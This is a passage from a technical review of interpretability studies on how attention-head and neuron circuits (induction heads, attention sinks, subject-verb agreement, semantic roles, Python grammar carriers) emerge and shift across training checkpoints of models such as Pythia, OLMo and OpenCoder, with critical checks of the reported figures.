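| OLMoE | layer 5 head 10; layer 7 head 0; layer 9 head 8; layer 12 head 14 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

Removing these heads nearly abolishes induction on this test, but the models do badly on it even with all their heads intact. OLMo 1B falls from 20 correct answers in 2,000 to one. Results from removing random heads, the control, can also vary widely. In a related experiment, Xu removed eight random sets of heads from Pythia 1B, and accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 28.3 percent depending on the set. A check on ordinary web text is more reassuring. At positions where the next token had already occurred, removing OLMoE's four induction heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads. Removing the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads also reduced accuracy on the random sequences to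 between 0 and 0.3 percent in all three models, as the two-step mechanism predicts.

### High recall and low overlap

Xu reports a recall of two-thirds within the first 2 percent of training, which seems hard to reconcile with a Jaccard overlap of about a third. The overlap compares the final circuit with the first circuit, which consists of the heads that pass the screen at the first checkpoint where any head passes. The head counts below are the ones consistent with his overlaps, his recall figures and the heads he names.

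| Model | First circuit at | Heads in it | Final heads | Shared | Recall | Jaccard overlap | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 billion tokens | 5 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 2/6 = 0.33 | 3/5 |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion | 1 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0/1 |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 5 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 2/7 = 0.29 | 3/5 |

Pythia 1B shows how both results can be true. After 6 billion tokens, or 2 percent of training, two of the three final heads already pass the screen. Three other heads also pass at that point but no longer do by the end of training, which lowers the overlap but not the recall.

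In OLMo 1B the same overlap has a different cause, because the circuit mostly grows. It starts with one head, which stays. A second head from the final circuit has joined by 10 billion tokens (0.3 percent of training), and the third passes only at the last checkpoint, with a selectivity of 56. (Xu elsewhere dates OLMo's first circuit to about 10 billion tokens, but an overlap of 0.33 fits only the single head at 2 billion.) At least one other head passed and later dropped out, since at least three heads passed at 23 billion tokens and at most two of them were in the final circuit.

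The recall figure of 67 percent for OLMoE is wrong, because its final circuit has four heads and recall must therefore be a multiple of 25 percent. Xu reports that two of the four were in place at 41 billion tokens, which is 50 percent, and the overlap of 0.29 implies that two were in place at 20 billion. The two-thirds claim therefore holds for Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, but the early figure for OLMoE is half. Finding every final head took much longer, requiring 27 percent of training in Pythia 1B, 33 percent in OLMoE and all of it in OLMo 1B.

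Heads with selectivities near the cut-off do not explain the turnover. The overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the cut-off from 30 to 100. OLMoE's two strongest induction heads at 20 billion tokens had selectivities of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training.

It would help to know early on which heads will last. Xu's other measure, the participation ratio, does not provide this. It describes how varied a head's output is across the test sequences:

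PR = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the output's squared magnitude that lies along its i-th principal direction. A head that writes nearly the same vector every time has a ratio close to 1. In Pythia 1B, the ratio of layer 4, head 4 rose from 2.6 to 27 by 0.5 billion tokens, before the head passed the induction screen at 6 billion. The ratio also rose in heads that later lost the pattern, and fell again as they lost it. A rising ratio is therefore an early sign that a head is specialising, but it does not show whether the specialisation will last.

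### What becomes of the heads that drop out

Because a head can stop showing the induction pattern and still contribute to induction, Xu tested the effect of removing the heads that had stopped showing it, both at the checkpoint where they first passed and at the end of training. In Pythia 1B, removing all three such heads lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points at the early checkpoint. At the end of training, removing them raised accuracy by 0.3 points, which is within the range of the random controls. By then, all three had become attention sinks, heads that direct much of their attention to the first token whatever the text is about.

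In OLMoE, the heads that dropped out took on different roles. Layer 10, head 2 also became an attention sink, and the final model lost only 0.3 points when it was removed. The two strongest early heads instead became duplicate-token heads. Removing one of them, layer 6, head 1, still took away 3.1 of the model's 4.8 points, although the head's induction selectivity had fallen from 156 to 1. Since both outcomes occurred in the same model, Xu attributes the difference to what the heads became and not to the architecture.

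Another OLMoE head supports the idea that duplicate-token heads matter for induction. Layer 3, head 15 was a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint, and its induction selectivity never exceeded 1. Yet removing it caused a 3.2-point drop, compared with about 0.5 for random heads. The screen therefore misses some of the heads that induction depends on.

How duplicate-token heads contribute is less clear. Xu describes finding the earlier A as a step of the induction mechanism, but in the mechanism Olsson and colleagues describe, the first head attends to the previous token and no duplicate-token head is involved. A model might locate the earlier A and then attend to the position after it, but this is only a possibility because Xu did not trace the connections between these heads.

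The rule that sinks stop mattering also has an exception in Xu's own data. In Pythia 410M, layer 11, head 14 counts as an attention sink, with a selectivity of 287 for the first token, but it also has a selectivity of 124 for induction. Removing this head alone halves the model's accuracy on the induction test. A head's strongest pattern may not be its only function, so it would be a mistake to dismiss every sink without an ablation. The evidence on what happens to individual heads is also limited, because each of the three large models comes from a single training run, and only OLMoE had induction heads that turned into duplicate-token heads.

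### Attention sinks appear later

An early checkpoint may have almost no attention sinks. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trace sinks partly to the requirement in transformers that a head's attention weights add up to 1, which means that a head with nothing useful to copy must still attend to something. The first token suits this purpose because its value vector is small, so copying it adds little. When Gu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model without requiring the weights to add up to 1, the share of sink heads fell from 45 to 2.5 percent and the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10.

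Sinks may still affect what a model computes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that sinks bias some heads towards nearby tokens. They also found that sinks and the very large activations that often accompany them can each be suppressed without making the model worse at predicting text.

Xu counted the heads that were most selective for the first token and had a selectivity of at least 30 for it, which corresponds to roughly a tenth of a head's attention. Gu and colleagues require an average of 30 percent of attention, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

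| Tokens | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 10.9% | – | – |
| 20–23 billion | 29.7% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| 80 billion | 46.1% | – | – |
| 104–117 billion | – | 7.4% | 42.2% |
| 264 billion | – | 70.3% | – |
| 300–419 billion | 57.8% (end) | – | 50.8% |
| 1.35–1.68 trillion | – | 80.9% | 71.5% |
| End of training | 57.8% | 80.9% | 75.8% |

In OLMo 1B, the number of sinks rose from 19 to 180 of the 256 heads between two sampled checkpoints. Three induction heads had already passed the screen at 23 billion tokens, when the model had almost no sinks. Someone who studied OLMo 1B at that point could have found most of its induction circuit but would not have known what most of its heads would eventually do.

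Xu calls the jump in OLMo 1B a sharp phase transition and the rise in the other two models gradual. This contrast depends on the scale, because OLMo's rise began so late that it looks sharp on a logarithmic one. The share of sinks grew by an average of 0.43 percentage points per billion tokens between OLMo's checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens, compared with 0.46 in OLMoE between 20 and 104 billion and 0.48 in Pythia 1B between 6 and 80 billion. Checkpoints between OLMo's two would show whether its rise was also abrupt on a linear scale.

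The late start is a real difference, but its cause is uncertain. Xu lists DCLM as the training corpus for both OLMo 1B and OLMoE, and attributes the difference to OLMoE's mixture-of-experts design. But he also calls OLMo's data "DCLM-aligned" in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, so the corpora may not match exactly. Optimisation could also matter. In 60-million-parameter models, Gu and colleagues saw sinks emerge after only 1 to 2 billion tokens, and later when the learning rate was lower.

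Xu also concludes that induction and sinks are separate transitions, 10 to 20 times apart in tokens. Xu measures this gap from when three induction heads first appear to when half of all heads are sinks. If we use a tenth of heads instead of half, the gap in OLMoE shrinks to a factor of two, and in Pythia 1B both milestones fall at the same sampled checkpoint. Only OLMo 1B clearly developed its induction heads first.

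The position of the sinks is partly predictable. None of the three models had sinks in layers 0 and 1 at any checkpoint. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) describes a similar boundary in the finished Llama-2-7B, where attention to the first token is low in the earliest layers and rises sharply at about layer 2. But the layers where sinks first appear are a poor guide to where they will be at the end of training. Layer 2 of OLMo 1B had no sinks after 117 billion tokens but had them in 14 of its 16 heads at the end. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), models with the architecture of Pythia 410M also developed strong first-token attention in the middle and later layers, but making a small change to the architecture, by adding a gate on the output of attention, largely prevented this. A model studied in place of another may therefore have far fewer sinks if its design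 is slightly different.

Once a head becomes a sink, it seems to remain one. Using a stricter cut-off of 50, Xu counted 11 sinks in OLMo 1B when they first appeared and 202 at the end, including all of the original 11. Pythia 1B went from 7 to 63 and OLMoE from 4 to 176, also without losses. The heads on an early list of sinks therefore all remain sinks, but the list misses about 90 percent or more of the final ones. An early list of induction heads includes many of the final ones, along with several that will not last.

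Sinks also persist when base models are trained further to follow instructions. Gu and colleagues found that the share of heads acting as sinks went from 92.5 to 92.9 percent in Llama-2-7B and from 99.0 to 98.9 percent in Llama-3-8B. It fell more in Mistral-7B, from 97.5 to 88.3 percent.

A method for finding induction heads can also stop working as attention sinks develop. Labelling each head by its strongest pattern finds induction heads easily while there are few sinks, but when most heads attend strongly to the first token, it ranks sinks ahead of induction heads. Xu avoids this problem by screening every head for induction separately, whatever its strongest pattern.

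### From induction to function vectors

A head can lose the induction pattern for a third reason, which a test with random tokens would not reveal. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied prompts that give ten examples of a task, such as pairs of antonyms, and then a new word to apply the task to. Some attention heads encode which task the examples demonstrate. Their combined output is called a function vector, because adding it to the activations for a prompt without useful examples can make the model perform the task.

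To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was. They then replaced one head's activation with its average over intact prompts for the same task:

function-vector score = P(correct answer, with the replacement) − P(correct answer, without it)

They averaged this over 37 tasks. For induction, they used a separate score, which measures how strongly a head attends to the right token in a repeated random sequence. They calculated both scores at eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

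Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, about 11 percent of the way through training, and continued to strengthen until the end. Many of them began as induction heads, with induction scores as high as those of the heads that remained induction heads. These scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

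The two kinds of head affect different abilities in the finished models. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the strongest 2 percent of function-vector heads, models with more than 1 billion parameters lost about as much accuracy on the example-based tasks as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the strongest induction heads reduced accuracy much more. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads on the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In the 70-million-parameter model, both kinds had similar effects on the example-based tasks, so results from that model alone would have been misleading about the larger ones.

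These results support Olsson and colleagues' caution about the end of training. At step 1,000, induction heads were already strong, the models were starting to improve at learning from examples, and function-vector heads had not yet appeared. The larger finished models do not use induction heads to learn from examples, although it would have been reasonable to conclude from step 1,000 that induction heads were responsible for the improvement. It is unknown whether they were responsible at that step, because the researchers report ablations only for finished models.

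Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone, which some heads stop performing once the more effective mechanism develops. This does not explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Alternatively, the heads may combine induction with something else, so that their induction score falls as their attention spreads over more positions. But removing function-vector heads that have little to do with induction still reduces accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with this view. A more direct test would be to remove induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

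Their findings also limit what we can conclude from Xu's inactive heads. Xu showed that the former induction heads in Pythia 1B no longer contribute to induction on random tokens. But random tokens contain no task to encode, so a function-vector head might well attend to the first token and look like a sink. Xu did not measure function-vector scores, so the heads he found inactive may still be useful on ordinary prompts.

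### Does circuit discovery need the final model?

Xu concludes from the high early recall that finding a circuit does not require the final model. An early checkpoint does work well for narrowing the search. Five heads chosen at random from the 128 in Pythia 1B would include an average of 0.12 final induction heads, while the early screen found two of the three. In OLMoE, a random choice would include an average of 0.08 final heads, while the screen found two of the four.

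Screening a checkpoint instead of the finished model has limited practical advantage, because both have the same number of parameters and screening either takes just as much compute. Xu suggests saving effort by using intermediate checkpoints that are already public, but the finished versions of these three models are public too. An early search is mainly useful when the final model does not exist yet.

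From the checkpoint at 6 billion tokens alone, a researcher could not tell which of the five heads in Pythia 1B would last. Layer 5, head 7 had a selectivity of 164, close to the 172 of layer 4, head 4, but the former later dropped out and the latter became the strongest head in the final circuit. Ablation would not have revealed the difference, because the three temporary heads were important at the time, as the 10.2-point loss from removing them shows. So even a causal test at an early checkpoint shows only what the model uses at that checkpoint.

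"Discovery" also overstates what Xu did, because Xu already knew which attention pattern to look for from earlier research on trained models. This procedure would miss a component that had not yet started performing its function. In Pythia 410M, the head that Dahiya and Blondin found suppressing the repeated name directed 6 percent of its attention to that name's second occurrence at step 2,000, 1.4 percent of the way through training, and 72 percent at step 3,000. A search at step 2,000 would probably have missed this head, even though that step falls within the period when Xu could recover much of the induction circuit.

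Early circuits sometimes last, though the evidence here comes from a small model and an artificial task. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model on simple stories, some of which contained a code word that the model had to retrieve later. Four heads in the first layer began to specialise at around step 800, as the model learned the task. Removing them then lowered accuracy from 98 to 40 percent, and removing the same four at step 10,000 lowered it from 99.5 to 17 percent. The heads that stood out differed across all six seeds, so they could not be predicted from one run to another.

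A circuit found late in training is a safer basis for predictions about further training. Xu also examined a 124-million-parameter model whose developer had trained it on one collection of web text and then continued for about 0.5 billion tokens on another. The same five induction heads passed the screen before and after the extra training, and the share of sinks remained at 20.1 percent. Both collections were in English and the second run was short, so the result may not extend to a longer run or to very different data, such as code.

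## Subject-verb agreement: a circuit that keeps changing after the behaviour settles

So far, attention heads have gained and lost functions while the models' answers stayed much the same. Subject-verb agreement makes it possible to follow the neurons in the MLP layers as well. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. A minimal circuit has to do three things:

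1. recognise the subject's number, singular or plural, and store it at the subject's position;
2. carry it to the position where the model predicts the verb;
3. raise the probability of the matching verb form.

Tigges and colleagues included subject-verb agreement but treated each MLP layer as a single component. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues tracked individual neurons as well as attention heads, in one run of Pythia 1B and ten runs of Pythia 410M with different seeds. "Final" again means the end of pretraining.

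### Necessity, sufficiency and k50

The test sentences follow templates such as "The guard near the doctors" and form pairs that differ only in the number of the subject. A model gets a pair right only if it prefers the correct verb form in both sentences, so a model that always chooses the singular scores zero. If we call one sentence of each pair the base and the other the source, the agreement gap is

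G = average of log [P(verb form that fits the base) / P(verb form that fits the source)]

A model that has learned agreement has a positive gap on base sentences and a negative one on source sentences. To test a set of components, Yao and colleagues ran the model on the base sentences and replaced the set's activations, either with their averages or with those from the source sentences. They then calculated

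necessity = [G(base) − G(averaged)] / G(base)

sufficiency = [G(base) − G(swapped)] / [G(base) − G(source)]

A necessity of 100 percent means the model has no preference left without these components. A sufficiency of 100 percent means swapping them has the same effect as changing the subject itself. For example, the final Pythia 1B has a gap of +3.48 on base sentences and −3.48 on source sentences. If swapping a set brings the gap on base sentences to −2.29, its sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / 6.96, or 83 percent. At 50 percent, the gap would be zero, so the model would have no preference on average. This is a looser standard than the 90 percent of reversed answers that He and colleagues required.

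To measure the size of the circuit, the researchers ranked all MLP neurons at the subject's position by their estimated contribution to the gap, which is the neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient of the gap. They then defined

k50 = the smallest k for which the top k neurons are at least 50 percent necessary and 50 percent sufficient

The k50 values are interpolated between the tested set sizes, which were all powers of two, so a k50 of 21 is an estimate from the results at 16 and 32.

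### Agreement is learned by step 2,000

At steps 256 and 512, the models always preferred the singular, and each got less than 2 percent of the pairs right. By step 2,000, 1.4 percent through training, the ten 410M runs had a median accuracy of 96.9 percent, with a range from 88.5 to 100. Median accuracy fell to 91.7 percent by the end of training, but the median gap hardly changed, from 3.35 to 3.39. Pythia 1B's accuracy fell from 99.0 to 94.8 percent. All its errors at the end of training occurred where the second noun differed in number from the subject.

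High accuracy much earlier in training can be misleading. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens. Grokking is a network's late switch from fitting its training examples to solving new ones. They tested the models on BLiMP, a collection of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and split the pairs by whether their key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. For five kinds of grammar, including regular subject-verb agreement, the models reached 80 percent accuracy on the familiar phrases first, though the delay for agreement was fairly short. Random splits of the same sizes did not explain the delay, but they do not control for word frequency, and familiar phrases probably also contain more common words.

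By step 2,000, Pythia has been trained on about 4 billion tokens, roughly 20 times as many as these small models, so it may well be past this stage. But a circuit from a very early checkpoint might handle familiar phrases rather than agreement in general.

### Fewer neurons, different heads

In Pythia 1B, the circuit kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off. The table shows k50 and the scores of three heads at the position where the model predicts the verb. A head's score is the lower of its necessity and its sufficiency.

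| Step | k50 | Layer 15 head 7 | Layer 15 head 2 | Layer 13 head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Two heads in layer 15 carried the subject's number at first, and a head in layer 13 gradually took over. The 410M runs followed a similar course. Their median k50 fell from about 470 at step 2,000 to about 20 at step 18,000, an eighth of the way through training, and was still about 20 at the end. The leading head changed in six of the ten runs, and no run had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end.

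A lower k50 means that the strongest neurons account for more of the effect, not that the others have stopped contributing. Yao and colleagues also measured this concentration without a 50 percent cut-off. In Pythia 1B at step 2,000, adding the 16 highest-ranked neurons to the heads produced 12 percent of the gain in necessity and 18 percent of the gain in sufficiency that came from adding 1,024 neurons. By the end of training, these shares had risen to 52 and 65 percent.

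The neurons at the top of the ranking were also fairly stable. All 21 neurons in Pythia 1B's set at step 18,000 had been in the larger set at step 8,000, and 18 were still in the final one. Across the 410M runs, a median of 85 percent of the neurons in a run's smallest set were present in every set from step 8,000 onwards.

### Runs that depart from the pattern

Seeds 3 and 4 of Pythia 410M are the clearest exceptions. Van der Wal and colleagues had already identified them as the only two outliers among 50 runs, because both had unusual final benchmark scores and loss spikes during training. Yao and colleagues found that k50 rose sharply when the loss spiked, around step 83,000 for seed 3 and step 123,000 for seed 4.

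Seed 3 lost none of its ability to make verbs agree, but its k50 rose from 12 at step 50,000 to 30 at the end of training, and the two sets of neurons did not overlap. Seed 4 lost much of the ability and had to relearn it. Its k50 rose from 35 to 255, the two sets shared only one neuron, and training ended before the larger set could shrink again. So a loss spike is a good reason to repeat an earlier analysis, even if the behaviour seems unaffected.

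Two runs without loss spikes also ended with larger sets of neurons than they had in the middle of training. In seed 2, k50 rose from 23 at step 50,000 to 48 at the end, and in seed 9 it rose from 36 to 58. Both runs mostly added to the earlier sets, though. The final set contained all 23 of the earlier neurons in seed 2 and 34 of the 36 in seed 9.

### The same neurons feed a different head

To find out how neurons and heads were connected in Pythia 1B, the researchers took the top 32 neurons at each of three positions: the subject, the preposition and the last word before the verb. For neurons at the first two positions, they swapped a neuron's activation and measured the effect on the verb. They then repeated the swap while holding fixed what one head read from that position. The part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head:

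effect through the head = sufficiency of the neuron − sufficiency of the neuron with the head's input held fixed

They used the reverse test for neurons after the heads, swapping a head's output and restoring the neuron. Early in training, the neurons mostly worked with layer 15, head 7. Later, many worked with both that head and layer 13, head 7, and by the end most worked with the layer 13 head.

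The neurons before the heads may not have changed much when layer 13, head 7 learned to read the subject's number from the residual stream. The head could use the output of neurons that were already there. This would explain why a list of neurons made early in training remains more accurate than a list of heads made at the same point.

### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues built a circuit for the final checkpoint of Pythia 1B from one attention head (layer 13, head 7) and 18 neurons. Ten of the neurons, in layers 1 to 12, detect plurals at the subject's position. One of these, in layer 5, has an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on other words. The head carries the subject's grammatical number to the last word before the verb, where the other eight neurons, in layers 14 and 15, act. Three of them promote the correct verb form and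 five oppose it. Ablating those five increases the gap between the correct and incorrect forms by 25 percent.

The circuit is 78 percent necessary and 83 percent sufficient. Keeping the same head but including all the MLP neurons in those layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, raises these figures only to 83 and 88 percent. A single direction out of the head's 256 has about the same effect as the whole head.

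The circuit also works well on sentences other than those used to find it. Its sufficiency was 80 to 89 percent in sentences with relative clauses and 82 percent in 80 sentences from Wikipedia. But it fell to 42 percent when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The neurons that determine the verb form may therefore work mainly directly after a noun.

The researchers chose some of the neurons by hand and do not present the circuit as complete. It omits layer 15, head 2, which still has a score of 14 percent, and all neurons at the preposition. It also omits the first MLP layer because ablating that layer disrupted the model's predictions too broadly to be informative, though this may be where the model first determines the subject's number.

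### Semantic roles: do the main components settle early?

The circuit for a related ability seems to be more stable. *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) studies how Pythia 1B predicts a word that plays a certain role in an event. After "The courier delivered the package to the", the model should predict a destination, such as "office", and after "The courier delivered the package with the", an instrument, such as "truck".

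For each of eight roles, they used a form of edge attribution to find the 20 most important components (attention heads or whole MLP layers). They considered a circuit settled once its sets of components at successive checkpoints had a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.6. Seven circuits settled between steps 128 and 5,000. The eighth, for the person who benefits from an action, took until step 50,000. They describe the later refinement as changes in how strongly components are connected rather than in which ones are connected.

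This standard allows a quarter of the components to change between one checkpoint and the next, since two sets of 20 reach an overlap of 0.6 if they share 15. The stability may also come largely from the MLP layers. In the final circuits that Aljaafari and colleagues describe, 14 to 16 of the 18 to 22 components are not attention heads, and Pythia 1B has 16 MLP layers. If the top-20 sets have a similar composition, they include nearly every MLP layer and would overlap heavily even if the attention heads changed.

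Some individual circuits also changed late in training. The circuit for times had almost no attention heads at step 71,000 but seven at the end, and the circuit for sources gained layer 3, head 7 only late in training. For several roles, the share of the model's performance that the circuit accounted for rose and fell sharply, even while the circuit's structure changed smoothly. The earliest dates are also doubtful, because by the researchers' measure, ablating the circuit for destinations already did consistent harm at step 0, before any training.

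The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a whole MLP layer can remain important while different neurons within it become responsible for the behaviour, and a set of 20 components can remain similar while its most important head changes. The finding that the main components settle early is useful for deciding which layers to examine, but not for choosing a head or neuron to monitor.

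A similar problem affects comparisons between models. Aljaafari and colleagues report that 51 percent of the components in Pythia 1B's circuits match those of a Llama model of similar size. Both models have 16 layers, so their MLP layers can be matched by number, but matching attention heads by number is meaningless.

### Syntax heads in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found a more abrupt change in grammar learning in BERT, a model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's heads attend from a word to a grammatically related one, such as from a verb to its object. In three runs with different seeds, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. These attention patterns appeared abruptly at the start of the drop, and accuracy on BLiMP began to rise quickly soon afterwards.

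To test whether the patterns were needed for learning grammar, Chen and colleagues added a penalty for attention between grammatically related words to the training loss:

loss = usual loss + λ · (attention between related words)

When λ was positive throughout training, the abrupt changes no longer clearly occurred. After 100,000 steps, these models scored 67 percent on BLiMP, compared with 74 percent for ordinary ones. The researchers conclude that the patterns are necessary for complex grammar. But 67 percent is well above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and they acknowledge that the model eventually represents some of these abilities in other ways. Barez and colleagues describe the result more cautiously, as a delay.

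Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps slightly lowered the loss at step 100,000, from 1.77 to 1.75, though this advantage faded in longer runs. Applying it for much longer prevented the abrupt rise in these attention patterns even after the penalty ended. So what a model learns early can affect which mechanisms it forms later.

The penalty tests whether a model needs a mechanism to learn an ability, which an ablation in a finished model does not test. For agreement in Pythia, Yao and colleagues suggest that the large early circuit serves as a scaffold for the smaller one, but they did not test this. Suppressing the two heads in layer 15 during training would show whether layer 13, head 7 can take on its later function without them.

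*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) uses grammatical attention patterns and induction heads as markers of an early phase change in training. According to Barez and colleagues, language models' predictions match human reading times best around this point, then match them less well even as the models get better at predicting text. A checkpoint from this period would therefore make the final model look more humanlike than it is.

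### What an early circuit would have shown

A researcher who examined Pythia 1B at step 2,000, when it got 99 percent of the pairs right, would have understood the broad algorithm. Neurons process grammatical number at the subject's position, and a few heads in late layers carry it to the verb, both at that step and at the end of training. The list of neurons from step 2,000 would also have been a good place to start, since it contained 70 of the 83 neurons in the set at step 5,000. A random list of the same length would have contained fewer than one of them on average.

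But the final set has only 31 neurons, so at least 94 percent of the 555 early ones are not in it. The researcher would also have chosen the wrong head. Layer 15, head 7 had the highest score at step 2,000 but ended at 3.9 percent, and the head that ended highest was not yet in the top five.

Two parts of the final mechanism had barely developed early in training. At step 8,000, the information that layer 13, head 7 read at the preposition had about a twentieth of the effect of the information it read at the subject. By the end, it had about half the effect, so the model had developed a second route for the subject's number. The neurons that determine the verb form also became more important. At step 2,000, the strongest neuron at the last word before the verb had an estimated contribution about a fifth as large as that of the strongest neuron at the subject. In the final model, its estimated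 contribution was 1.7 times as large. The early heads were in the last layer, so the model could do little further processing of their output. The algorithm kept its outline but gained steps that an early description would have lacked.

A leading head's early score gives some indication of whether it will keep its lead. Across Pythia 1B and the ten 410M runs, all five leading heads that scored below 60 percent at step 2,000 had lost their lead by the end of training. Four of the six that scored above 68 percent kept theirs. The other two were a head in seed 8 that had scored 85 percent and one in seed 4 that had scored 94 percent, though the seed 4 run later had a loss spike. Eleven runs are too few to establish a rule.

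For Pythia 1B, step 18,000 would have been a much better choice. Layer 13, head 7 already ranked first, and most of the neurons in the set were also in the final one. Accuracy had been high since step 2,000, so it gave the researcher no reason to wait. Comparing the circuits at two or three checkpoints would have shown that the circuit was still changing.

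## Neurons that carry Python grammar and facts

In the agreement circuit, the few dozen neurons with the largest effect on the verb mostly kept their function after the circuit shrank. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) followed much larger groups of neurons for 169 pieces of Python grammar. None of these groups stopped changing, even after two trillion tokens of training.

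The neuroscience term "representational drift" means that the neurons responding to something an animal has learned change over days or weeks while its behaviour stays the same. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, analysed recordings from mice that had learned to run through a virtual maze. Some neurons in the parietal cortex fire mainly at certain places in the maze. Of those with a strong preference, 60 percent changed it within two weeks and 80 percent within 30 days, though the mice performed as well as before. On any one day, a weighted sum of the neurons' activity gave a fair estimate of the mouse's position, but when the same weights were used on other days, the error grew with the number of days in between.

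### How to find a construct's carriers

OpenCoder-1.5B is a language model for code with 24 layers of 6,144 neurons each, or 147,456 in total. Wilam examined 35 checkpoints from a single pretraining run, from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion tokens. The learning rate was constant throughout, so "the end" means the last checkpoint before any learning-rate decay.

A construct is one named piece of Python, such as the keyword `for` in a loop or the built-in function `len`. For each construct, Wilam generated 720 prompts in which the word plays its grammatical role, as in `for x in range(n):`, and 720 in which the same word occurs without that role, for example inside a comment. A collection of ordinary code supplied each neuron's usual mean μ and spread σ at similar positions, which puts all neurons on a common scale:

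z = (activation − μ) / σ

score = average z with the word in its role − average z with the word outside it

The subtraction removes any response to the word itself. The 7,373 neurons with the highest scores, the top 5 percent, are called the construct's carriers. The name is slightly misleading because the scores measure only how strongly neurons respond, not whether the model uses them.

A different sample of prompts would pick out somewhat different neurons even if the model had not changed. To measure this noise, Wilam drew the whole collection of prompts twice from the same design. The two resulting carrier sets share 84 percent of their members at a trained checkpoint and 28 percent in an untrained model, while two random sets would share 5 percent. At a trained checkpoint, the choice of prompts alone therefore produces 16 percent turnover, and only turnover beyond that counts as a change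 in the model. The true noise is probably a little higher, since both draws use the same eight basic code patterns for each construct and vary only the code around them.

### Three timescales

Wilam measured behaviour as the loss at positions where the grammar determines what can come next, such as the colon after `for x in y`. Only 16 of the 169 constructs have such positions, so the results on behaviour and ablation are based on those 16 constructs and one training run. They give 24 series of losses, one for each combination of construct, role and token. Between 4.19 billion tokens and 84 billion (4 percent of the way through training), the loss fell in 15 series, stayed flat in six and rose in three. From then until the end of training, it stayed flat in 20, rose in four and fell in none. The model's loss on its training data kept falling, so it was still learning other things.

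The table shows how much more the loss rose when Wilam removed a construct's current carriers than when Wilam removed random sets of the same size. The loss at a position is −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability that the model gives the right token. An extra loss of 0.40 nats multiplies this probability by e^−0.40, or about 0.67, cutting it by about a third.

| Tokens | Median extra loss | 95% interval | Constructs where the carriers did more harm than all 320 random sets |
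|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 0.06 nats | 0.02 to 0.14 | 2 of 16 |
| 84 billion | 0.25 nats | 0.03 to 0.66 | 8 of 16 |
| 2.03 trillion | 0.40 nats | 0.10 to 0.70 | 8 of 16 |

Wilam concludes that the model's reliance on its current carriers grows throughout training. The early growth is fairly clear, but the evidence for later growth is weak. The intervals at 84 billion tokens and at the end of training overlap almost entirely, and the number of constructs in the last column stays the same. A safer conclusion is that the model relied on its current carriers at least as much at the end as it had when the loss levelled off.

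Wilam measured the carrier sets for all 169 constructs and found that their membership kept changing throughout training. Turnover depends on how far apart two checkpoints are, so it should be compared only between pairs the same distance apart. Over 1,000 steps, or about 4.2 billion tokens, turnover exceeded the noise by 54 percentage points at the first checkpoint and by 19 points at 84 billion tokens. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the excess fell from 40 points at 84 billion tokens to 30 near the end of training. About 46 percent of a typical set still left over that last interval, and noise accounts for only 16 points of this. Sets of the top 1 or 2 percent of neurons did not settle either, and the full list of scores changed in much the same way, so the result does not depend on the 5 percent cut-off.

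### Removing the old carriers

For anyone working with partly trained models, the most important test is whether the carriers found early in training remain carriers later. Only 14 percent of a construct's carriers at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end of training, even though the loss had already levelled off by 84 billion. Two different constructs typically share 13 percent of their carriers, so the early list matched the construct's final carriers hardly better than another construct's list might.

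For the 14 of 16 constructs where it was possible, Wilam removed the old carriers from the last checkpoint. This raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random sets did (interval −0.01 to 0.42), so the test could not distinguish the old carriers from random sets. Removing the current carriers raised the loss by 0.28 nats more than removing the old ones (interval 0.11 to 0.77).

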